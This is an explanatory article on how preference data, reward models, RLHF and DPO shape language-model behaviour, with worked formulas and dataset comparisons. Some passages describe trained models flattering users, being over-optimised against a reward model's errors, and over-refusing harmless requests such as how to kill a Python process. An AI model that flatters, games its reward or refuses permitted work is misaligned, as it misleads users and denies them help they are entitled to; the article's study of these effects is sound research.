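# How the quality and diversity of preference data shape the behaviour of language models

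## How preference data train a language model

Preference data record which of two or more responses to the same request a person, or another model, judged better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these data to shape how a model answers. The first and largest stage of training teaches a model only to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, so a model fresh from that stage tends to continue a question instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models complete the sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, before tuning, gives George W. Bush and then continues into governors, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same model, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency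 and stops.

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into a tuned one. It uses preference data, which are raters' comparisons of answers, alongside worked examples of good answers and, more recently, tasks that a computer can mark. The tuned model applies what it learned from the comparisons to requests that no rater saw, so biases in the data become habits, such as writing long answers broken into lists, flattering users, presenting one set of values as everybody's, and repeating the same few jokes.

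### One pair, three draws

In a preference pair adapted from an example of Lambert's, the prompt, which is what the user typed, is "I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." Response A is "You'll be fine. Go through the slides a few times, sleep, and stop worrying about it." Response B is "That sounds hard, and nerves the night before are normal. Do one quick run-through now, choose the two points you want people to take away, and then let yourself rest." The rater, the person or model that gives the judgement, picked B. The complete record consists of the prompt, B as the chosen response and A as the rejected one.

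The record doesn't include the rater's reason for choosing B. B is warmer, opens by acknowledging the worry, gives more usable advice and is nearly twice as long, at 30 words against 16. Any of these might have influenced the rater, and training relies only on the pattern across thousands of such records. Being chosen also doesn't make B a good answer. As Lambert points out, both responses in a pair may be wrong, and the less wrong one is still marked as chosen. The data can also omit how strongly a rater preferred one response. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had its early raters place each comparison on an eight-point scale, then reduced the result to a win or loss for training.

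How does a whole dataset of such pairs come about? Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write it as three draws in sequence, each of which depends on what came before:

P(prompt) × P(responses A and B | prompt) × P(label | prompt, A, B)

The vertical bar means "given". Someone supplies a prompt, one or more models write candidate responses, and a rater judges them. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) uses the same decomposition and extends it to larger candidate sets and to scores as well as choices.

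Preference data can fall short in the choice of prompts, the sampling of responses, or the labelling. The prompts can leave out whole kinds of request. An all-English dataset, for example, contains no direct evidence about what a Hindi speaker wants from an answer in Hindi. The sampled responses can be too alike. If both responses in every pair are bulleted lists, the labels cannot show whether raters would have preferred a paragraph. Movva and colleagues use the term *measurable preference* for a trait that differs within pairs, so that labels could reveal a preference about it. An *expressed preference* is a trait that predicts which response won. Labelling can fail by producing the wrong expressed preferences, since a hurried rater may reward length or confidence where the developers wanted accuracy. The order of these steps matters when the budget is limited, because careful labelling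 cannot make up for responses that were never generated.

### From pairs to a score

A pile of wins and losses is awkward to train on directly. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to turn paired comparisons into a scale, much as chess ratings do with games. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score s(x, y), and that the gap between two scores fixes how often one response beats the other:

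P(A beats B | x) = σ( s(x, A) − s(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 between the scores gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

This assumption lets the model predict the results of comparisons that no one has made. If raters pick A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, the model predicts that they would pick A over C nine times in ten. Such predictions are useful when they are true. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, observe that Bradley-Terry underlies both of the main training methods and that it can be the wrong model. People's choices sometimes run in a circle, with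 A over B, B over C and C over A, and no set of scores can reproduce a circle. A simpler problem is that the model cannot distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half of the raters strongly want A and the other half strongly want B, the pooled record is 50–50 and the fitted gap is zero, just as it would be for two responses nobody cares about.

To get scores for responses that no rater has seen, developers train a reward model. They take a language model, usually one that has already learned the question-and-answer format, and have it output a single number in place of the next word. Training then goes pair by pair. The reward model scores the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻, and the training procedure adjusts its internal weights to reduce this loss:

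loss = −log σ( s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) )

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the rater's label. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. A pair therefore changes the reward model only slightly if the model already predicts the label well, and much more if the label is surprising, even when the rater chose that label by mistake.

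Even a well-trained reward model predicts human choices only moderately well. Movva and colleagues fitted one to each of seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, and measured how well it ranked the outcomes. The average score was 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the shortfall comes from noise and some from disagreement between people, but the two cannot be distinguished when only one person rates each pair.

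### From a score to a tuned model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for the raters. The model in training writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the early recipes that algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can go. A newer one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to the same prompt and favours those that beat the group's average. Either way the aim is to maximise

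average of s(x, y) − β × KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the model in training, and the average runs over the prompts x and the responses y that π generates. The reference model π₀ is the model before preference tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over π's responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under π than under π₀. Beta (β) sets how heavily that movement is penalised. With β at 0.1, a response that has become ten times likelier loses 0.23 points of score, so the change is worthwhile only if the response scores better by more than that.

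The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy for human preferences. It was trained on a limited set of responses, so a language model optimised freely against its scores will eventually produce text that scores well but reads badly. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to its starting point, while a smaller β allows it to be optimised further for the score, including the score's errors.

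Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. The trick is algebra. The model that best solves the RLHF problem gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(s/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this means that a response's score equals β times the logarithm of how much likelier the tuned model makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry looks only at the gap between two responses to one prompt, so the extra term cancels and the loss needs no scores at all:

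loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

The first ratio measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since tuning began, and the second measures the same for the rejected one. Training widens the gap between them. At the start, π and π₀ are the same, so both ratios are 1 and the implied probability of the rater's label is 50%. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, then at β = 0.1 the implied probability rises only to about 53%, so widening the gap further would still reduce the loss substantially.

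In theory, RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, but they can produce different results when the preference pairs leave some kinds of responses uncovered. DPO compares only responses already in the dataset. RLHF has the model write new ones and relies on the reward model to extrapolate to them. Developers can narrow the difference by building DPO pairs from *on-policy data*, which are responses written by the model being trained, at or near its current state.

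Results comparing DPO with reinforcement learning are mixed. Türkoğlu's overview for engineers, *Large Language Models* (2026), cites the original DPO experiments on summarising text, which used models of at most six billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO about 57%. Lambert, considering the larger systems of 2026, finds that reinforcement learning continues to perform better despite its added complexity, but admits that the advantage is hard to quantify.

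### Quality, diversity, coverage, skew, adaptation

People use "bad data" to mean several different faults, which need different repairs. *Label quality* is how well the labels match the judgement that the developers mean to teach. *Response quality* is how good the candidate responses are, regardless of which one is preferred. When a careful rater picks the better of two poor responses, the label quality is high but the response quality is low.

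*Diversity* is how much the prompts, responses or raters in a dataset differ from one another. *Coverage* is the extent to which the dataset includes the prompts, responses and raters that matter in use, so measuring it, unlike measuring diversity, requires knowing where the model will be used. A dataset can vary widely in tone and layout and still miss the differences that the model's users care about.

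The remaining two terms describe the tuned model. *Skew* is a systematic tendency in its behaviour that the people it serves would generally not choose. A model that nearly always refuses to help someone poison another person is not skewed in this sense, because few people would want it to behave differently. *Adaptation* is how well the model adjusts to users, languages and tasks that were rare or absent in its preference pairs.

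A preference dataset can be labelled accurately and still miss some of the preferences people hold. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would welcome a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate replies produces only secular ones, the dataset won't show that some raters prefer religious replies, even if every rater labels every pair carefully.

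The reverse case comes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter their own prompts, see two anonymous responses and vote. The data are diverse because visitors can ask anything and the responses come from many competing models. But Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by about 31 percentage points, with length held equal. Where that pattern was strongest, the losing response had correctly refused a toxic request and the winner often contained unsafe content. The votes may accurately record what those visitors liked, but they are wrong as examples of when a public assistant should refuse.

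### The datasets that recur

OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT established the three-step recipe of worked examples, reward model and RLHF. It relied on about 40 mostly English-speaking raters and almost entirely English data. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that this group did not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them, as Türkoğlu notes. Even so, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

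Much of the public research since then relies on a few open datasets. The counts below for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment come from Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment. The counts for PRISM come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The LMArena releases are the ones that Movva and colleagues analysed.

| Dataset | Size | Who rated | What wrote the responses |
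|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 comparisons, all in English | 115 people | Anthropic's own models |
| UltraFeedback | About 64,000 prompts, four responses each | GPT-4 | 17 models, commercial and open |
| LMArena votes | Two releases, of about 100,000 and 140,000 | Visitors to the website | Many competing models, two at a time |
| PRISM | 27,172 rated exchanges in 8,011 conversations | 1,500 recruits born in 75 countries, of whom 1,396 held conversations | 21 models |
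| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons, 66% not in English | 3,603 paid raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | One model, prompted for varied answers, plus a default Llama answer in the first turn |

A dataset can look large in the size column but represent few people. HH-RLHF averages nearly 1,500 comparisons per rater, so its many labels reflect the tastes of a small group, whereas the median rater gave 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. HH-RLHF and PRISM also have only one rater per prompt, so there is no way to tell a rater's mistake from a real difference of opinion. Community Alignment has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts.

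Preference datasets also differ in the kind of label they collect. PRISM's participants used a slider to score responses from 1 to 100, and its designers told the models to keep to 50 words so that length would not sway the participants. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's sample still leans white, Western and educated, and that everyone in it speaks English. UltraFeedback also started as scores. Lambert describes how its users turn these into pairs by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

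### What still rests on preference data

UltraFeedback is an example of a wider shift from human raters to models. According to Lambert, one human judgement in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. The best-known form of AI feedback is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a set of principles, and a model reads a prompt, two responses and one or more of the principles, then picks the response that fits better. This produces an ordinary preference pair, so the rest of the training can proceed as before. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) says that the burden shifts from overseeing raters to auditing the written principles.

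AI labels are cheap, but Lambert's rule of thumb is that they have low noise and high bias, while human labels are noisy but low in bias. According to Song, model judges are known to favour responses from their own model family, longer responses, and whichever response comes first. Frauen and colleagues explain that if a judge systematically favours long responses and no unbiased human labels exist to correct it, collecting more judgements only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

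For mathematics and code, developers can often do without a judge. A program compares the answer with a known solution, or runs the code, and the result is the reward. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, drove the rise of reasoning models and now takes a growing share of training compute. It checks whether an answer is correct, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers still have to decide what else to reward, such as style, consistency or length, and by how much.

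Rubrics fall between the two. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for a given prompt, and a model judge checks a response against each criterion and adds up the results. This extends automatic scoring to open-ended work, but some rubrics still depend on preference data. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the researchers trained a model to write rubrics for long research reports and rewarded it when a rubric ranked the report that human raters had preferred above the one they had rejected. The rest of the reward came from a check of the rubric's form and a model's grade of its quality, so the human comparisons were the only direct evidence of what readers wanted.

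Published recipes mix all of these. Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs, then verifiable rewards on only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made verifiable rewards famous, relied mainly on them and added preference reward models at the end to refine general behaviour. NVIDIA has combined human comparisons with model feedback. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and also lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

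We can't put a percentage on this because the leading companies do not publish their full training recipes. Models now seem to learn much of their correctness from automatic checks, while tone, length, when to refuse and whose values to assume still seem to depend on comparisons made by people or machines. According to Lambert, companies regard their human preference data as a major competitive advantage and keep their practices largely to themselves. Outsiders do most of their testing on the open datasets in the table and on models much smaller than the ones people use every day.

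## What training does with gaps and imbalances in the data

Preference tuning can amplify small imbalances in its dataset, so that a format that wins slightly more comparisons than it loses ends up in nearly every answer. It can also make an answer that appears in no pair more or less likely, for reasons unrelated to the answer's merit. Most of the theory about these effects concerns DPO, because researchers can write down exactly which model minimises its loss.

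### How a small majority becomes a habit

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, express that ideal model in terms of the dataset and the reference model. For a prompt x, let π_w(y|x) be the share of chosen responses that are y, and π_l(y|x) the share of rejected responses that are y (w and l stand for winner and loser). The optimum is

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β) × π₀(y|x)

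The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side needs rescaling until the probabilities of all responses add up to one.

Pan and colleagues prove this with calculus, but counting wins leads to the same formula. Take any two responses a and b, and assume, as the proof does, that the chosen and rejected responses in a pair come independently from π_w and π_l. Pairs in which a beat b then occur in proportion to π_w(a) × π_l(b), and pairs in which b beat a in proportion to π_w(b) × π_l(a). Dividing one by the other gives

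odds that a beats b = ( π_w(a) / π_l(a) ) ÷ ( π_w(b) / π_l(b) )

The DPO loss is lowest when the model's implied odds that response a is preferred to response b match the odds in the preference data. The logarithm of the implied odds is β times the change that tuning has made to the log-odds of writing a rather than b. To match the data, that change must equal the data's log-odds divided by β, so tuning multiplies the model's odds of writing a rather than b by the data's odds raised to the power 1/β. This result doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model being true.

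Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with a list half the time and with prose the other half. Lists make up 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones. The ratio π_w/π_l is therefore 1.5 for lists and 0.67 for prose, a 2.25-fold difference. At β = 1, the optimal model favours lists by odds of 2.25 to 1, so it produces them 69% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds rise to 2.25 to the tenth power, or about 3,325 to 1, and lists make up over 99.9% of answers. The lower value is the realistic one, since Pan and colleagues put common values of β between 0.03 and 0.1.

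The 69% is also how often lists beat prose in this dataset, since a list beat prose in 36% of pairs, prose beat a list in 16%, and 36 out of 52 is 69%. A model tuned to the optimum at β = 1 would therefore reproduce the raters' split, while at β = 0.1 the minority's preference almost disappears. RLHF has the same optimum here. A reward model fitted to these win rates scores lists 0.81 above prose, so moving from half lists to all lists raises the average score by 0.41, while the KL penalty for that change at β = 0.1 is only 0.07. Neither objective rewards keeping some prose for the people who prefer it.

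Many datasets break the independence assumption. For example, if every pair compares a list with a prose answer, a chosen list always comes with rejected prose. If lists win 60% of those comparisons, the true optimum is 60% lists at β = 1 and 98.3% at β = 0.1. The closed form therefore overstates the lean towards lists in this case, although at β = 0.1 a user who wanted a paragraph would hardly notice the difference.

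In practice, training stops before it reaches the optimum. At β = 0.1, the log-odds of a list would have to climb from 0 to 8.1. Each pair's effect on the weights is multiplied by β, so the steps are small. They shrink further as the implied odds approach those in the data, because the pairs that prose won increasingly cancel the effect of the pairs that lists won. Developers also lower the learning rate during a run and stop after a few passes over the data; Pan and colleagues made two. Stopping early limits the model's lean towards lists but doesn't remove it. A model that had covered a quarter of the distance would write lists 88% of the time, and one that had covered half would write them 98% of the time. Developers have to measure how far a run gets for a trait such as length.

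### Good answers that appear in no pair

According to Theorem 4.1 in the same paper, a step of DPO training does not change the probability of a good response that has no chance of appearing in the dataset. The proof treats each response's log-ratio, log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), as a quantity that training can change independently of the others. The loss contains only the responses in the pairs, so its derivative with respect to an absent response's log-ratio is zero, and Pan and colleagues conclude that the response's probability stays the same.

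Training changes the weights that a language model uses to compute raw scores for all its responses. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. Because the probabilities must add up to one, changing some of them usually changes the others. Suppose responses A, B and C each start at one third, and the data contain only pairs in which A beat B. An update that adds 1 to A's raw score and subtracts 1 from B's leaves C's raw score unchanged, but C's probability falls to 24%. If the model had started at 10% for A, 60% for B and 30% for C, the same update would raise C to 38%, because B loses more probability than A gains.

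Because responses share the model's weights, training on one response also changes the probability of similar ones. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, examined this in a toy problem with 100 possible responses, each described by 16 numerical features. They drew 10,000 preference pairs from the first 50 responses and kept the best response out of the data. Both DPO and a reinforcement learning method raised the probability of that unseen best response, even while the probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. The researchers then removed the features, so that nothing learned about one response carried over to another. DPO still raised the average probability of unseen responses, but the rewards for those responses were now random, and the responses could be arbitrarily bad.

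Pairs that omit a response contain no direct evidence about it, so training changes its probability only through rescaling or through its resemblance to responses that raters did compare. If two unseen responses share no features with the compared ones, their odds relative to each other stay the same, even if one is excellent and the other dreadful. If they do share features, the resemblance may be helpful or misleading. In Zhang and colleagues' example of the grieving user, where every reply in the data is secular, a warm religious reply may still become more likely if warmer replies tend to win, whether or not the user wants a religious one.

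### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

Pan and colleagues argue that developers with a limited budget should spend it on finding better responses to choose rather than clearer failures to reject. When the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, the closed-form optimum reduces to π_w, the distribution of chosen responses, so the tuned model just imitates them. At the lower β in common use, the optimum gives more weight to whatever is most over-represented among the chosen responses, but it still can't favour an answer that never appears there.

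To test this, they started from an eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that had not yet had preference tuning. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, another open dataset, and gave each prompt five responses, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. They then built DPO datasets that held one side of the pair fixed and varied the other. The scores below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with fixed reference answers. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7.

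| What varied | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response low, medium, high, best (rejected always the worst) | 15.2, 17.0, 17.4, 20.9 | 25.8, 26.7, 30.9, 36.5 |
| Rejected response high, medium, low, worst (chosen always the best) | 19.6, 19.3, 19.2, 20.9 | 33.6, 34.2, 34.5, 36.5 |

On UltraFeedback, better chosen responses added 10.7 points and worse rejected ones added 2.9. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the Open Assistant models scored 61.2, 61.3, 61.2 and 62.8 as the chosen responses improved, so the paper overstates the pattern when it describes performance as climbing with chosen quality on every benchmark. Poor chosen responses could also reduce accuracy at following precise instructions, which fell from 74.3% before DPO to 66.5% in the worst case.

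The gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses seems to matter little in itself, although a larger gap often accompanies better results. Widening the gap by swapping in worse rejected responses, while keeping the chosen responses identical, gained only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Raising the quality of the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant gained 7.1 to 8.7 points. This helps explain why generating more candidates and keeping the best improves results, since a larger set is more likely to contain a very good response.

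Pan and colleagues also considered a dataset in which the chosen responses are fixed and the model generates new rejected responses during training. They prove that at small β, DPO then nearly reduces to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen responses. This happens because pushing down random samples from the model has no net effect on average, since the responses it writes often are also pushed down often. On UltraFeedback, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8.

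These experiments measured quality, as scored by a single reward model, and their results don't carry over to skew. Rejected responses may add little to quality and still determine which surface traits the model picks up. In the example of lists and prose, how far the model leans towards lists depends on the ratio between the share of lists among the chosen responses and their share among the rejected ones. If a developer raised the rejected share from 40% to 60%, the ratio would be 1 for both formats and the optimum would return to half lists, with no change to the chosen responses.

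### How much of the space the data must cover

Theorists measure gaps in a dataset with a *coverage coefficient*. If π is the model of interest and μ(y|x) is the probability with which the data-gathering process produces response y, the coefficient is

C = the largest value of π(y|x) / μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses

If a model would give step-by-step answers 40% of the time, and the process that generated the data produces them 2% of the time, the ratio of the two is 20. If the process never produces them, the ratio is infinite. Song and colleagues distinguish two conditions. *Global coverage* requires the ratio to stay below some limit for every possible model, including one that always gives the same obscure answer, so the process must give every response at least a minimum probability. *Partial coverage* requires a limit only for models within a given KL divergence of the reference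 model.

"The Importance of Online Data: Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning via Coverage" proves that DPO on a fixed dataset needs global coverage, whereas RLHF can manage with partial coverage. Its counterexample for DPO has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model writes only A and B, so C never appears in the data. Suppose, to choose illustrative numbers, that A and B are equally good and the reference model writes each half the time. The ideal tuned model then does the same. A model that writes A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20% has the same DPO loss as the ideal model, because the loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B have changed relative to each other, and both have shrunk by the same factor. Yet a fifth of its answers are C, which may be gibberish. The objective that DPO was meant to optimise penalises KL divergence from the reference model. That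 divergence is infinite here because the reference model never writes C, so the model is infinitely bad by that objective.

The failure still occurs under the published proof's stricter condition, which requires the model's implied scores for A and B to be nearly right in absolute terms as well as relative to each other. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.022 in each score is enough to release that 20% of probability.

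RLHF avoids this failure because it keeps sampling from the model being trained. If the model begins to write C, C appears in the samples and incurs a very large KL penalty. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF optimum from the reference model cannot exceed 2R/β, so coverage matters only within that distance. The scores must be bounded, because a reward model that gave C an unlimited score would bring the failure back. In practice developers clip or normalise the scores.

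The guarantee is loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 20, which allows a typical response to become hundreds of millions of times more likely than under the reference model. Fresh samples also cannot add an answer that the reference model never writes, because the RLHF optimum only rescales the reference probabilities, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero.

Song and colleagues used their analysis to design hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It trains on a fixed set of pairs, as DPO does, and adds a KL penalty on fresh responses, which need no labels. In a summarisation task with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and the divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. HyPO still did worse than PPO, so uncontrolled drift probably explains only part of DPO's disadvantage.

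### How often each comparison appears

The proof establishes that the DPO loss cannot rule out the leaky model, but not that training would produce it. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, doubt that it would. They found a different failure that can occur even when the data cover every response and the labels are accurate and unlimited in number.

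A model with a limited number of weights can express only some patterns of scores. From these, DPO selects the one whose predicted win rates are closest to the raters' win rates, with each comparison counting in proportion to how often it appears in the dataset. If the model can express the raters' true scores exactly, these proportions don't affect the optimum. Otherwise, DPO can't match every win rate, and the frequent comparisons have the most influence on which pattern it selects.

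Their example has three responses, which can stand for three formats. A short paragraph has a true score of 3, a list 2 and rambling prose 1, and the reference model uses each a third of the time. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, which makes lists likelier and short paragraphs less likely, or the reverse:

list : short paragraph : rambling prose = e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1

Suppose nearly all the pairs compare lists with rambling prose. Lists win 73% of these comparisons, and DPO raises θ to fit. At β = 1, lists rise to 67% of answers, while short paragraphs, the best format, fall to 9%. The average true score drops from 2 to 1.85, so tuning on accurate labels has made the model worse. If nearly all the pairs instead compared lists with short paragraphs, DPO would lower θ, short paragraphs would rise to 51% of answers, and the average true score would rise to 2.2.

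Since the reference model gives each format a probability of one third, no model's coverage coefficient can exceed 3. Global coverage therefore isn't sufficient for DPO to find the best model. Song and colleagues prove that it is sufficient if the model's implied scores closely match the true ones on the data, but a model with one adjustable number cannot match them that closely.

It is less clear how much this matters for a model with billions of weights, though Gopalan and colleagues point out that the number of possible prompts and responses is far larger than the number of weights. They also built a corrected method, AuxDPO, which gives each response in the dataset its own adjustable score correction. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before tuning, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3%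 after AuxDPO. The gain is large, but the test didn't vary how often each comparison appeared, so the sensitivity to counts remains a prediction for full-sized models.

### What on-policy data add

A dataset collected once has fixed coverage. In on-policy training, the model writes new responses after each round, raters or a judge model compare them, and the next update uses the new pairs, so coverage changes as the model does. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this happens.

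They define coverage by the features of responses instead of counting individual responses. The coverage coefficient is large if the ideal model's answers would vary a lot in some feature, such as directness, but the sampled answers hardly vary in it. This is close to Movva and colleagues' idea of a measurable preference.

The first batch comes from the reference model and has to be large enough to overcome its poor coverage. If it is, the updated model lands close enough to the ideal one that its own responses are more informative, the next update has a smaller error, and so on. With C as the initial coverage coefficient, ε as the error that developers will accept and R as a limit on how far the ideal model lies from the reference model, the number of pairs required grows roughly as

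fixed dataset, in the worst case: C / ε²
on-policy training: the larger of R² / ε² and C × log(R/ε)

For C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the two expressions give about 100,000 and 3,900 pairs, ignoring constants and smaller factors. C appears in both because on-policy training draws its first batch from the reference model. If that model almost never writes the kind of answer people want, the first batch won't contain it.

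Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, attribute the fact that a better model is also a better source of data to the KL penalty. They use an average of the coverage ratio instead of its maximum, and prove that a model's coverage of the optimum improves as its score on the penalised objective rises. Without the penalty this need not be true, because a model that always gives the second-best answer can score almost as well as the optimum and still never produce the best one. The penalty rules out such rigid models by keeping the optimum itself spread across answers. The proof contains a constant that grows exponentially as the penalty's weight, β, shrinks, so it supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

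In an experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct and UltraFeedback prompts, Kim and colleagues compared DPO on fixed data with the on-policy version. Three passes over the fixed data gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 41.3%, up from 32.0% before tuning. Three on-policy rounds gave 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%. In a separate summarisation test, the fixed-data model stopped improving after the first pass and then got worse, while the on-policy model kept gaining over five rounds. However, the fixed-data model in that test reused the pairs from the first round, while the on-policy model received new labels each round, so some of its advantage may have come from having more labels.

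On-policy data don't make up for poor chosen responses. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that included the model's own responses, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were mediocre. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

Repeated rounds can also magnify an imbalance, depending on which model serves as the reference. Kim and colleagues keep the original reference model throughout, but some methods, such as REBEL, measure each update from the previous round's model, so the effect compounds. In the example of lists and prose, the odds on a list would grow by a factor of 2.25 every round even at β = 1. Lists would make up 92% of answers after three rounds and 99.9% after ten, the same share as the optimum of a single round at β = 0.1. In Kim and colleagues' tests, REBEL's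 win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and slipped to 42.9% by the fifth. The on-policy process also converges to the labeller's preferences, so a biased judge model produces a biased result sooner.

Kim and colleagues prove that a mixture can work better than sampling only from the current model. Half of the responses come from the current model and half from a fixed distribution that spreads them as evenly as possible across the features. With this mixture, two rounds are enough, and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on the reference model's coverage. They did not test this on a language model, and the calculation requires knowing in advance which features matter and solving a separate design problem for every prompt.

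## Choosing prompts and generating the responses to compare

When a preference dataset leaves out a kind of prompt or response, a model trained on it treats that kind like similar ones in the dataset. The best-measured failure this causes is over-refusal, where the model turns down harmless requests.

### Whose requests the prompts represent

Builders of a preference dataset can write the prompts themselves, ask raters for them, or open a website and keep what visitors type. Community Alignment used the first two methods. Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write prompts for everyday uses such as editing, travel planning and career advice, and told it to avoid health, politics, misinformation and several other sensitive subjects. This gave 1,146 prompts in English, which professional translators put into the other languages. The researchers then asked raters to write their own prompts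 about something that mattered to them, such as religion, family or politics. These prompts could cover subjects that Llama had to avoid, but people who have just been asked about their values may not type what they would ask a chatbot on an ordinary day.

Translating English prompts into another language doesn't make them represent what its speakers would ask. In one survey, the same team removed a few English prompts that made no sense in other countries, including one about getting a good score on the SAT, the American university entrance test. Missing questions are harder to notice than irrelevant ones, because a set that starts in English never contains the questions that only a Brazilian or an Indian student would ask.

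The French government took the third route. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes its public website of the same name, which opened in October 2024 to collect preferences from French speakers. Existing data seemed likely to serve French badly, because French made up 0.16% of the text used to train Llama 2 and 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large open collection from the team behind LMArena.

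As on LMArena, visitors type any prompt and vote between two anonymous responses. They can also continue the conversation or react to individual messages. The site names the models and estimates the energy each one used only after the vote, so that neither can influence it. Visitors don't need an account and aren't paid. By 7 February 2026, the site had gathered more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes and offered 104 models. About 89% of the material was in French.

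These are real French requests, but they come from a particular group of users. Natural science and technology account for 17.7% of the topic labels and education for 14.3%, compared with 3.2% for health and 2.5% for food and cooking. Termignon and colleagues suspect that heavy use in schools and universities explains this skew. It may well grow, since they expect more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through Pix, a national platform for digital skills. The site has no user accounts and little information about who voted, so nobody can reweight the votes to match the French population. The privacy filter removes whole conversations that contain personal data, about 5% of the total, and probably removes more letters and medical questions than homework.

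Developers also can't train on all of the data. The French state publishes it under an open licence, but responses from proprietary models and some open-weight ones may be used only for analysis and evaluation. Developers can still generate new responses to the prompts, but the votes apply only to the old ones. compar:IA is therefore less useful as a set of ready-made preference pairs than the number of votes suggests, but more useful as a sample of what French speakers ask.

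### How harmful prompts teach a model to refuse harmless ones

Safety data typically pair harmful prompts with refusals. If nearly every prompt containing "kill" comes with a refusal, a model can learn to refuse because of the word itself. Researchers test for this with harmless requests that sound dangerous. For example, the test set XSTest includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

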